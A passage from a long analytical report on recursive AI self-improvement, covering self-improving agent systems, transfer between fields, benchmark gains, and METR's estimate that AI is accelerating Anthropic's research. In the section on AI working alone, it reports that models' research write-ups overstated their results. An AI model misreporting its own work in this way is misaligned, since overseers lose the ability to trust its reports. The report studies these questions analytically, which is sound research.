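Srikanth and colleagues also tested whether the improved agent was a better improver, in what they call an ignition test. They copied the best agent from the first 50 steps, then had the improved agent rewrite the copies in three runs of 50 steps and the engineers' agent do the same in three more. The average final scores were 0.780 with the improved agent and 0.782 with the engineers' agent. The improved agent got close to its final score after about 20 steps instead of 40, but with only three runs each, this could be chance. Running the test often enough to be sure would have cost too much. An improver is much more expensive to test than the agents it produces, which is a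 serious problem for anyone who wants early warning of a recursive loop.

### Do the gains compound?

Liu and colleagues also distinguish, throughout their survey, between improving an agent and improving the system that improves it. A fixed improver can produce a series of better agents, so such a series does not prove that the improver is getting better. They recommend giving the original and revised improvers identical copies of a system and equal budgets, then comparing the gains.

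The clearest positive result reported comes from MetaRSI-v1, a system that keeps improved versions of itself along with its policies for changing its data, model and surrounding code. In the second round, a revised improver gained 7.2 points, compared with 4.9 for the original. Over five rounds, the totals were 26.2 and 20.7. Revising the improver therefore gave it a useful advantage, but the gains shrank from round to round with both improvers, and these figures don't account for the resources used to make the revision.

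One would expect this if the remaining problems get harder faster than the improver gets better. Liu and colleagues treat the result as evidence about one setting and conclude that improvement over a few generations does not establish sustained acceleration. No system in their survey has shown gains that compound over many generations.

Most of these loops are also very short. Five rounds, or seven accepted changes, are too few to tell whether a loop is starting slowly or petering out. Genewein and colleagues suggest looking for "recursive improvement scaling laws", which would help predict how such loops behave as they grow. Finding them would take many more rounds, and probably loops that retrain the underlying model. The Darwin Gödel Machine, *Hyperagents* and AIDE² did not retrain theirs, partly because training is expensive.

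The table compares the main systems.

| System | What improved | Did the improver get better? | Where the gains levelled off | What carried over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurisko | Fleets, chip designs and its own heuristics | Yes, but with a lot of help from Lenat | No powerful new heuristics in mathematics; changes to its control code caused bugs | Some general heuristics survived a change of rules, but Lenat had to describe each new field by hand |
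| AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero | The network's play | The network produced better practice games, but the learning algorithm stayed the same | Go slowed after about three weeks; chess was nearly flat after four hours | The human-written method worked in three games, but no skill passed between them |
| AlphaEvolve | Algorithms, including code for training Gemini | Very slightly, through 1% less training time | The kernel could save about 5% at most; Google has published no newer total | It works in many fields, but each needs its own evaluator |
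| Darwin Gödel Machine | A coding agent's tools and methods | Probably, for coding | 50% on SWE-bench after 80 rounds, with no longer run | Gains carried over to other models, benchmarks and programming languages |
| Hyperagents | Agents for several tasks, and the procedure for improving them | Yes, in short experiments | No sign yet of self-acceleration | Better ways of improving agents carried over to mathematics grading |
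| AIDE² | A research agent's search and memory | Unclear after three runs of each version | Five improvements in the first half of the run, two in the second | Gains carried over to four outside benchmarks, including weather forecasting |

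## Whether gains in one field carry over to others

Some of the gains made by AIDE² and the hyperagents carried over to new tasks, but all of those tasks could be scored automatically, unlike most work on contracts or peace treaties. An explosion that starts in mathematics and code could become general if training in those fields also makes an AI better at work that can't be scored automatically. Otherwise, it would stay local or have to reach other fields some other way.

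### Mathematics

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. When Tier 4 came out in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). Epoch AI later reported 13% for GPT-5 Pro in *FrontierMath Tier 4* and 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro in *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 97.6% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. The last two scores come from a revised version of the test, so they aren't strictly comparable with the earlier ones, but the revision is unlikely to explain most of such a large rise.

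GPT-5.4 Pro's score on the original FrontierMath Tier 4 problems doesn't seem to come from memorized answers. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has 28 of the 48 problems with their solutions, but the model solved 25% of those and 55% of the 20 that Epoch AI had kept back.

The models have also solved problems that had no known answer. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents new results on ten open problems. An internal version of Astra found these results for roughly $2,000 in total at the company's prices. In another case, the best proof for more than a decade showed that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann recently lowered this bound to 240, and Astra then helped to lower it to 186. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) also mentions advances from Anthropic and Google.

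In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. The model had tried roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The manuscripts fall into 372 groups of related results, so about one problem in eleven led to something worth posting. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026), but mistakes in most other fields would take longer to find.

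Astra also writes code, fills in forms and works on legal documents, unlike AlphaZero, which people built for board games, so this was not a case of a narrow system improving itself. OpenAI had also taken a general approach a year earlier, when one of its models reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Willison (2025) quotes the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, who said the model got there "not via narrow, task-specific methodology" but through general-purpose reinforcement learning and more computation per problem. When a general model transforms one field, the result can look much like a local explosion from the outside. We can tell the two apart by checking how the same model's other abilities changed.

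### One model, very uneven gains

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on many kinds of work. The last column of the table is calculated from the scores and shows the fraction of the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol's score and a perfect score that GPT-6 Astra closed.

| Test | Kind of work | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Turning known software flaws into working attacks | 78.5% | 100% | 100% |
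| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Extremely hard mathematics | 83.0% | 97.6% | 86% |
| SRE-Bench | Working out what a program does without its source code | 55.9% | 88.0% | 73% |
| Terminal-Bench Science | Scientific work on a computer | 22.4% | 64.6% | 54% |
| FrontierCode Main | Clean code for existing projects | 47.5% | 53.3% | 11% |
| HealthBench Professional | Health care | 60.5% | 63.4% | 7% |
| GeneBench Pro | Genetics | 32.3% | 37.1% | 7% |
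| DeepSWE | Software engineering | 72.7% | 74.1% | 5% |
| MedChemBench | Medicinal chemistry | 47.4% | 49.3% | 4% |
| LifeSciBench | Life sciences | 59.9% | 60.3% | 1% |

Scores rose sharply in mathematics and computer security but barely changed in medicine and biology, which is roughly what we would expect if ability grows mainly where a program can check the answers. But scores on two of the software tests also barely changed, and code is among the easiest things to check. Some of the pattern may reflect what OpenAI chose to train for. Some may come from the tests, since a benchmark with ambiguous questions or a few errors in its answer key can have a ceiling well below 100%.

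AI is better at some parts of biology than others. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that Claude designed protein binders, which are proteins that attach to a chosen target, at least as well as leading human experts. Checking the designs is slow and expensive because somebody has to make and test the proteins, but the design work happens on a computer. Terminal-Bench Science also suggests that AI can improve quickly at the computational part of science while its scores on biology tests hardly change.

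### Lack of ability and unavoidable delay

*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts mathematics, where checking a candidate solution costs almost nothing, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. Slow tests give a model little data to learn from, though a model that learns more efficiently might overcome this. They also delay the confirmation of good ideas, and even with a more intelligent model, researchers would still have to wait for a disease to run its course.

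A drug trial is the clearest example of such a delay. In September 2026 Insilico Medicine gave the first patient dose in a large final-stage trial of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that it found with AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well, according to *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (September 2026).

In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said AI saves them an average of nearly seven hours a week. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as physical experiments and data collection. About 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, while about 25% said theirs had shrunk. Hall notes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the scientists came from online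 panels, so frequent AI users may be overrepresented.

A growing backlog of untested ideas is a sign of delay, because ideas are arriving faster than laboratories can test them. The time scientists spend checking AI's work is better evidence that AI lacks ability. Among scientists who save time with AI, 89% spend more than a tenth of the time saved checking its work, and 46% spend more than a quarter. Codreanu also told Gamble (2026, *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*) that discovery still depends on kinds of work that AI may not yet do very well.

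A model by Anthropic's economists gives a rough idea of how much each problem matters. For Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), they classified about 207,000 research sessions and estimated how far AI could raise scientific output on a fixed budget. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) reports these estimates:

| | Computing | Laboratory sciences |
|---|---|---|
| Current AI, widely adopted | 1.96 times | 1.41 times (chemistry) |
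| AI does everything except physical work | 15–16 times | 3–4 times |

In the second row, AI is good enough to do all the non-physical work in both columns. The remaining difference between them is mostly due to hands-on work, which takes up about 40% of researchers' time in the laboratory sciences. Better AI could therefore more than double the current gain in chemistry, but matching the gain in computing would also require fully automated laboratories. Robots can currently handle only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and the Stanford scientist James Zou told Hall that experiments on animals are much harder to automate.

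The estimates are scenarios, and they leave out part of the cost of equipment and materials. Actual use of AI follows a similar pattern. Park (2026), in *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서*, a Korean summary of the same study, reports that scientists used Claude two to four times as much as their working hours would predict on the fifth of tasks where AI was predicted to be most capable. They hardly used it on the bottom fifth, which includes most physical tasks. But a language model assigned the capability scores, so they are not an independent measure of what AI can do.

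*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of biology tasks. It is unclear whether the models gave poor advice or the novices lacked the manual skill to follow good advice. The models also date from when the best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 was about 5%, so the result is weak evidence about current ones. Repeating the trial now would show whether laboratory advice improved during the year in which AI transformed mathematics.

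### Persuasion

AI is already extremely good at persuasion, even though persuasion has no fixed rules and whether an argument works depends on the listener. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

This makes it hard to argue that AI can surpass people only in formal subjects. It also weakens Reed's argument about missing data, unless the models got the practice they needed from conversations with users. But persuasion is easier to score than most social tasks. Researchers can measure a donation within minutes of the conversation, while a diplomat may wait years to find out whether a treaty held, and even then can't be sure what would have happened without it.

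The result also doesn't show how the models became persuasive. They might have learned to persuade from the many arguments in their training text, or from later training on conversations. Practice at mathematics might have helped too, but a test of the finished model can't separate these causes.

### Experiments on transfer

Researchers can test whether gains carry over by training a model in one field and testing it in others. *When Domains Interact* (2026) did this with Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, using reinforcement learning on mathematics, science, logic or puzzles. The model's score on a standard mathematics test rose by about 20 percentage points whichever of the four fields it was trained in. Its science results improved somewhat after training in other fields, but its results in logic and in puzzles each hardly improved without training in that field.

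A model that gets much better at mathematics by practicing puzzles had probably already learned a lot of mathematics from text and needed to learn to use it. If so, the 20-point gain is good evidence that training can help a model use knowledge it already has, but weaker evidence that training can create knowledge in a field where it starts with little.

Gains seem to carry over mostly from mathematics to code, even though both fields require careful reasoning and have automatic checks. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) trained small models to pick the best of several proposed answers. Practice on mathematics made them better at choosing between programs, but practice on programs helped little with mathematics. One possible explanation is that software tests give a less reliable reward, since a program with a bug can pass if no test triggers it, and a correct one can fail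 because of its formatting. Another is that code involves many details specific to programming.

*ROSS* (2026) found a similar asymmetry in a larger model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which was trained again on selected parts of its own earlier attempts. After training on mathematics, the model improved on every test of coding and following instructions. After training on code, it lost 1.77 points on one mathematics competition and gained 1.61 and 2.70 on two others. These changes are small, since the first competition has 30 problems and 1.77 points is about half a problem.

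Training on one field can also worsen performance in another. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a review of training environments, describes experiments in which training on mathematics helped with logic puzzles and vice versa, but adding code often made results worse. Training on code alone lowered mathematical performance by 3.31%. In *When Domains Interact*, by contrast, puzzles hardly benefited from training on other subjects. The experiments used different data and training setups, and transfer may depend on these as much as on the subjects.

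The most important question for a global explosion is whether practice in mathematics helps with work that isn't a reasoning puzzle. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) examined models trained only on mathematics and found limited gains outside it. Reinforcement learning did less damage to other skills than fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate worked examples. Preserving a model's skill in a field such as medicine is useful, but a global explosion would require that skill to improve.

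All these experiments used models far smaller than GPT-6 Astra, and most of the skills they tested can be scored automatically. Larger models might transfer more, especially if they train on hundreds of kinds of task at once. The evidence so far supports transfer between neighboring subjects, but there is hardly any evidence on whether gains carry over to contracts or diplomacy.

### The common factor in benchmark scores

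Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI compared model rankings across benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind and 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds, such as mathematics and coding.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied principal component analysis to models' benchmark scores. This method finds the weighted sum of scores that best captures the differences between models. This sum accounted for about half of the variation. Its weights were all positive and fairly similar, so it looked like a measure of general capability, comparable to *g* in people.

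But the same pattern would appear if AI companies trained each skill separately. Suppose one team at a company raises its models' mathematics score by ten points a year, and another does the same for law using completely different data. Over five years of models, the two scores will be perfectly correlated, even though neither team helped the other. In a real example from Epoch AI, METR's results cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart would rank in much the same order on almost any test.

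Epoch AI calls the two possibilities "deep" and "contingent". In a deep world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at everything, so a developer who improves that ability improves the model at every task. In a contingent world, each ability has to be improved separately, and models get better at everything only because customers want them to and companies pay for the work.

The analysis found a second, much weaker factor. Models scored high on it if they were good at working as agents but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, so the factor was named "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics, which is modest evidence for the contingent view. By September 2026, however, Claude Fable 5 was scoring 87.8% on the revised FrontierMath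 Tier 4, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic may have put more work into mathematics, or its models' general ability may have risen enough to make up the difference.

Some researchers doubt that such factors explain much. *ADELE technical blog* argues that they poorly predict how a model will do on new tests or in real use, and recommends defining a moderate number of basic capabilities in advance. Benchmarks also leave out work that nobody knows how to score, such as a peace negotiation, so even a perfect correlation among benchmarks would not show that the common factor extends to that work.

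The truth is probably between these two views. Training on a large part of what people have written gives a model broad ability, which would explain why further training on almost anything brings out its mathematical ability. Reinforcement learning then seems to add gains that are much more concentrated in particular fields and closely related ones. The results for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra fit this well. Astra closed 86% of the gap in mathematics but only 1% in the life sciences, where an improvement in a single underlying ability should have closed more, unless the biology test was already near its ceiling.

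A global explosion would still be possible if gains in one field did not carry over to others. Automated researchers could do the separate work that each field requires, perhaps very quickly for accounting and much more slowly for diplomacy. Growth would then spread one field at a time, and the fields where reliable feedback takes years would come last.

### A test that would separate the two views

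Epoch AI suggests finding a benchmark that measures something unusual, making sure no model has trained on it, and seeing whether scores on it rise with general capability. This is hard because outsiders don't know what models were trained on, so they can't tell what would be unusual. Tests that the best models do badly on also attract more attention, which could make AI look less general than it is.

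A controlled experiment would avoid much of this. A company could make two copies of a model that has finished its general training, then train only one of them further, on mathematics and code but not law. Practicing lawyers would compare contracts drafted by the two copies without knowing which was which. Both copies would have been trained on the same legal texts, so those texts couldn't explain a difference between the contracts.

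If the lawyers preferred the trained copy's contracts about half the time, the extra practice in mathematics had not carried over, but if they preferred them 70% of the time, some of it had. The company should then repeat the experiment with ten times as much training and with a larger model, and do the same for fields such as diagnosis and negotiation. If the preference kept rising as mathematics improved, that would be strong evidence for a deep ability. If it stayed near 50% in every field while mathematics scores rose sharply, the contingent view would be right about this kind of training, and each new field would need its own training.

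## How much of AI research AI now does

*The Last AI Built by Humans*, a September 2026 paper by 35 Chinese researchers, divides self-improving AI into five levels according to how much of its own improvement a system controls (The Rundown AI, *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors*, 2026). People lead most of the work at the lowest levels, and the AI takes over more of it at higher ones (Live Science, *Could AI ever build itself?*). At level 5, a system can change the machinery that improves it. Huxiu's *递归自我改进（RSI）成为AI新热词* (2026) reports that most current systems are at levels 2 and 3, where they look for their own ways to improve and decide what experience to learn from. Two obstacles to reaching level 5 are that models tend to forget old skills when they learn new ones and that research judgment is hard to automate.

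Level 5 is close to the strict sense of recursion, in which the improver itself gets better. The hyperagents did part of this in short experiments, since they could edit the procedure that changed them. But the levels only rank what a system controls, so a system that rewrites its own improver could still make it worse.

AI's level of autonomy can also vary within the same laboratory. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on a model for mathematics and search, rates AI's autonomy on each task using another five-level scale. At level 3, AI does routine work but people approve the important decisions. At level 4, it plans and carries out work toward a goal that people set, and at level 5 it also chooses the goal. Running experiments and deploying models reach level 4, while designing a model's architecture and learning algorithms is generally at level 2 and never above 3. Only one of the 99 ratings is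 a 5.

According to Yang, a researcher quoted in Der Spiegel (2026), a truly self-improving system would need only one instruction, to develop a superintelligence, and would break that goal into smaller tasks by itself. With today's models, Yang says, people still decide which part of the code to improve and have to check the results.

### Anthropic's figures on its own work

The most detailed public figures come from *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published through its Anthropic Institute in June 2026. Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before Claude Code became available in February 2025. The company's typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

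The amount of code written is a weak measure of progress, though. Suppose an engineer used to spend half the week writing code and the other half deciding what to build, reading results and talking to colleagues. If Claude wrote all the code instantly, the engineer could finish at most twice as many projects of the same kind. The engineer might still merge eight times as much code, because Claude writes longer programs or because code that used to be too much trouble now seems worth having. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity.

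Some of the extra code also has little to do with research. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error in the company's programming interface by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought this would have taken a person four years. But the company probably wouldn't have spent that long on it without Claude, so the estimate overstates the time saved.

Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out what eight times as much code implies about research productivity (Kwa 2026). In all the economic models Kwa used, researchers become more than twice as productive if every line is as good and as concise as before 2025. Others at METR disagree. The assumption about quality is strong, because many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and only about equal by mid-2026.

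In March 2026, Anthropic also asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, then its strongest model, than they would without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that, taken literally, the answer would mean AI was as useful as giving every technical employee four hours for each hour that passes, for meetings and thinking as well as for coding. The post calls this very unlikely.

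When people estimate how much AI speeds up their work, they may count work that matters less. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported gain in the value of the work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. Both answers are guesses, because respondents can't observe how much they would have done in the same month without AI.

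Tests with a fixed goal show more clearly what Claude can do by itself. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. But Zinner and Beacon Bot (2026) repeat Anthropic's warning in *Better Models, Better Tools, or a Positive Feedback Loop?* that the size of the gain depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Engineers have already spent years improving real training code, so a 52-fold gain there is unlikely.

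In a harder test, Claude agents worked on the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of a performance gap that each method closed. Two human researchers closed 23% of it in about a week. The agents closed 97%, after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. They came up with every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

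Anthropic has also tried to measure judgment. It took 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken the work in a wrong direction, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether Claude's choice was better than the researcher's. It preferred the model's choice 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview five months later. Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, so these results don't show that Claude's judgment is better than a researcher's, and the increase is more interesting than either number.

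### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

These figures all describe parts of the work. METR sent staff to Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, to find out whether the company's models were improving faster. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), their time added up to the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They held around fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyze the data.

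The main measure of progress was how fast the models' scores rose on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared the period since October 2025 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025.

| What METR estimated | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from AECI | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range under other ways of analyzing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
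| Estimate that includes models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgment | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

In one year, Anthropic made as much progress as would have taken 1.9 years at its old pace. AP (2026) reported this as developing AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos Preview, with progress otherwise as fast as before. He thinks Anthropic's newer, unreleased models rule that out and raise the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. METR is more cautious, and says only that these models make a lasting change in pace look more plausible than a one-time jump.

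The lower figure of 1.4 is the best reason to doubt the main estimate. METR says Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The first explanation would suggest that 1.9 is too high, and the second that 1.4 is too low. Both figures describe the same company over the same months, so much of the uncertainty comes from the measure, and a few more months of data from the same index wouldn't remove it.

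METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI. At 1.9 times the old pace, this gives

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. With the lower estimate of 1.4, it would have raised it to only about 1.3 times. METR is much less sure about the cause than about the acceleration itself, and thinks that other factors influenced the first increase in late 2025. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it.

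More staff and more compute for experiments could also explain the faster progress. Zinner and Beacon Bot note that one Anthropic employee told METR that hiring was probably the biggest reason. After accounting for growth in research compute, Tadepalli attributed less than half of the acceleration to AI. METR saw more evidence than Tadepalli did, but it can't share most of it.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the start that Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and that it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other AI developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers have to take the 80% largely on trust because the reasons for it are among the parts removed. Even METR and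 Anthropic's researchers are unsure how to interpret much of the removed evidence.

The estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, where success is clearly defined. Lorica says it is uncertain how well the findings apply to more complex real-world work. Given how uneven AI's recent gains have been, Anthropic's models might be improving twice as fast at mathematics and code but hardly any faster at work that is hard to score.

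METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but it also found no clear signs in AECI that the pace keeps rising. If a very good tool made research permanently twice as fast, the index would climb along a steeper but still straight line. The line would curve upward if each better model made the next round of research faster. METR says other evidence makes such a curve more plausible, but Anthropic redacted that evidence too.

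The difference between 1.9 and 2 matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic reaches the threshold when capabilities advance, or look set to advance, twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just under 2, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

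METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of July 15 were low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed this threshold. Anthropic wrote in a filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the definition. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks the company already meets it. The interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so nobody can tell whether the true figure is above or below 2, and it would make more sense for the company to prepare as though it had crossed the threshold.

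There is less evidence about other companies. OpenAI reports that experiments per active experimenter were at their highest in August 2026, based on figures starting in January 2025, but its compute had also grown a lot. According to Willison, a chart from the company shows the median researcher's daily spending on AI rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August, which would be $150,000 per researcher over a year of 250 working days. The spending figures show how much OpenAI's researchers use AI but not how much faster they make progress.

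### How much faster the researchers must be

Doubling the pace of overall progress takes much more than doubling researchers' speed. Cotra works out how much more in three steps, each of which depends on an assumption.

The first assumption is that overall progress comes from two sources that multiply together, training compute and better software. In terms of growth rates, the two simply add up. Write c for the old growth rate of training compute and a for the old growth rate of software efficiency. If compute keeps growing as before and the total has to double, software must speed up by a factor s such that

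c + s × a = 2 × (c + a), which gives s = 2 + c/a

If compute and software used to contribute equally, s is 3, and if software contributed twice as much as compute, s is 2.5. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about how large the acceleration is and how much of it AI has caused.

Next, Cotra assumes that better software comes from researchers' labor and compute for experiments, that the two matter about equally, and that each can partly make up for a shortage of the other:

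software progress = constant × √labor × √compute

If AI adds only labor, the labor needed grows with the square of the speedup in software progress, so making progress 2 to 3 times faster takes 4 to 9 times as much labor.

The last assumption is that ideas get harder to find, so after several months of faster progress each further gain takes more work. The number of human researchers is growing no faster than before, so AI's contribution has to keep rising to maintain the new pace. Cotra therefore raises the estimate to about 10 times, but says it could plausibly be substantially higher or lower.

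This speedup is greater than each researcher would get from a team of ten. Ten people can't do ten times the work of one, because they have to coordinate and wait for one another. Cotra compares the speedup to a bubble in which a researcher experiences ten days for every day that passes outside, and doubts that any amount of hiring could have sped up Anthropic's research this much.

The result depends heavily on the starting figures. The table repeats the calculation for different amounts of acceleration, before adjusting for ideas getting harder to find. It assumes that training compute and software contributed equally to past progress.

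| Overall pace due to AI | Software progress needed | Labor needed if labor and compute matter equally | Labor needed if labor matters twice as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.7 times | 2.1 times |
| 1.7 times | 2.4 times | 6 times | 3.8 times |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times | 5.2 times |

The first row uses METR's estimate for all developers and the second uses its main estimate. Both assume that 80% of the acceleration is due to AI. So METR's figures could mean that AI has only doubled the researchers' effective labor, or that it has multiplied it by six or more. The table also assumes that compute for experiments has grown only at its old rate. If it has grown faster, a smaller boost to labor from AI would explain the result.

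Anthropic's staff informally say they now get about 12 times as much done with the company's internal models. Cotra finds this surprisingly close to the calculated figure of 10, but it is weak support because Anthropic itself thought its staff's earlier answer of 4 was too high. Still, the calculation helps show that modest changes in overall progress can hide very large changes in how researchers work.

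METR's main estimate, if it is right about both the pace of software progress and its cause, is some evidence against the strongest version of the compute objection. If researchers and chips were strong complements, as in the earlier example where a thousand times as many researchers only doubled the research effort, no amount of AI labor could make software progress 2.4 times as fast.

Cotra writes in the subtitle of her post that the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, but METR could not confirm from the index that it does. The result still surprised well-informed people. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

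### When AI works alone

AI has done much worse when researchers have asked it to do a whole research project by itself. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a new training method and compared their results with a good method that people had recently found and neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, although each study used thousands of dollars' worth of experiments.

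The models' write-ups overstated their results. In a self-improvement loop without people, this may be a bigger problem than the small gains. A company can discard a method it knows is weak, but a system that relies on its own exaggerated report will use that method to train its successor.

Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. Both already had information about the human method, so their results provide little evidence about whether they could have invented it. Inventing the method was probably not the only difficulty, because having this information was not enough to fully solve the task.

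*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) gave agents two research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all of the engineering. The original authors then judged the results and rejected both. Two questions are too few to estimate a success rate, and authors may be hard on an approach that differs from their own. But they also knew the questions best, and real research has to pass the same kind of judgment when no program can score the result.

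METR had seen the same weaknesses when it tested Claude Mythos Preview before its release. METR gave the model an unpublished machine-learning task that depended on five key insights. The model rediscovered four of them, while Claude Opus 4.6 had found two. An experienced engineer would have needed several days to a week to find, test and implement the same insights. But the model did not distinguish good ideas from bad ones very well, did not test its hypotheses enough, and was too confident in its conclusions.

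By contrast, the best model needed less compute than human experts on the easily checked problems that Jaffe and Sherburn used. So AI seems to do strong research when it has a clear score to improve, but much weaker research when it has to decide for itself whether it has found anything.

### Why both results can be true

AI could make Anthropic's researchers several times as productive and still be unable to do good research without them. These findings are compatible because METR studied people and AI working together, while Epoch AI and Kirgis and colleagues studied AI working alone.

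Suppose a research project takes ten days. A researcher spends one day choosing the idea and judging the result, and the other nine writing code and running experiments. If AI does those nine days' work almost instantly, and there are enough chips, the researcher can finish ten projects in the time that one used to take. Without the researcher, the AI can still run ten projects, but if it picks poor ideas and can't recognize good results, they may be worth less than the researcher's one.

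Anthropic similarly argues that each researcher can steer far more work than before if people spend most of their time setting the direction, which it puts at a "single-digit fraction" of the work, and Claude handles the rest. In the interview notes that Zinner and Beacon Bot quote, two researchers describe how people can now try more of their own ideas. One says that people used to skip ideas that took a day or two to program, and that programming them now takes almost no effort. Another credits promising new directions to colleagues who could "spam 10 ideas" at the agents and see which ones worked.

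Anthropic, for example, rebuilt its system for managing code because the old one could no longer handle the number of changes. As engineers used Claude more, the number of changes they merged rose from about 2,500 a day in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September. Claude helped build the replacement quickly, but a team of seven people made the design decisions and reviewed every change.

The two kinds of evidence also concern different kinds of progress. Epoch AI asked for one new method as good as a recent human discovery. Anthropic argues that such discoveries are rare and that most progress comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. An AI that is very good at this work could make the company's models improve much faster even if it never invents anything important. But some of the small improvements may depend on a few big ideas that people had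 earlier. If so, progress would slow once the company had fully used those ideas.

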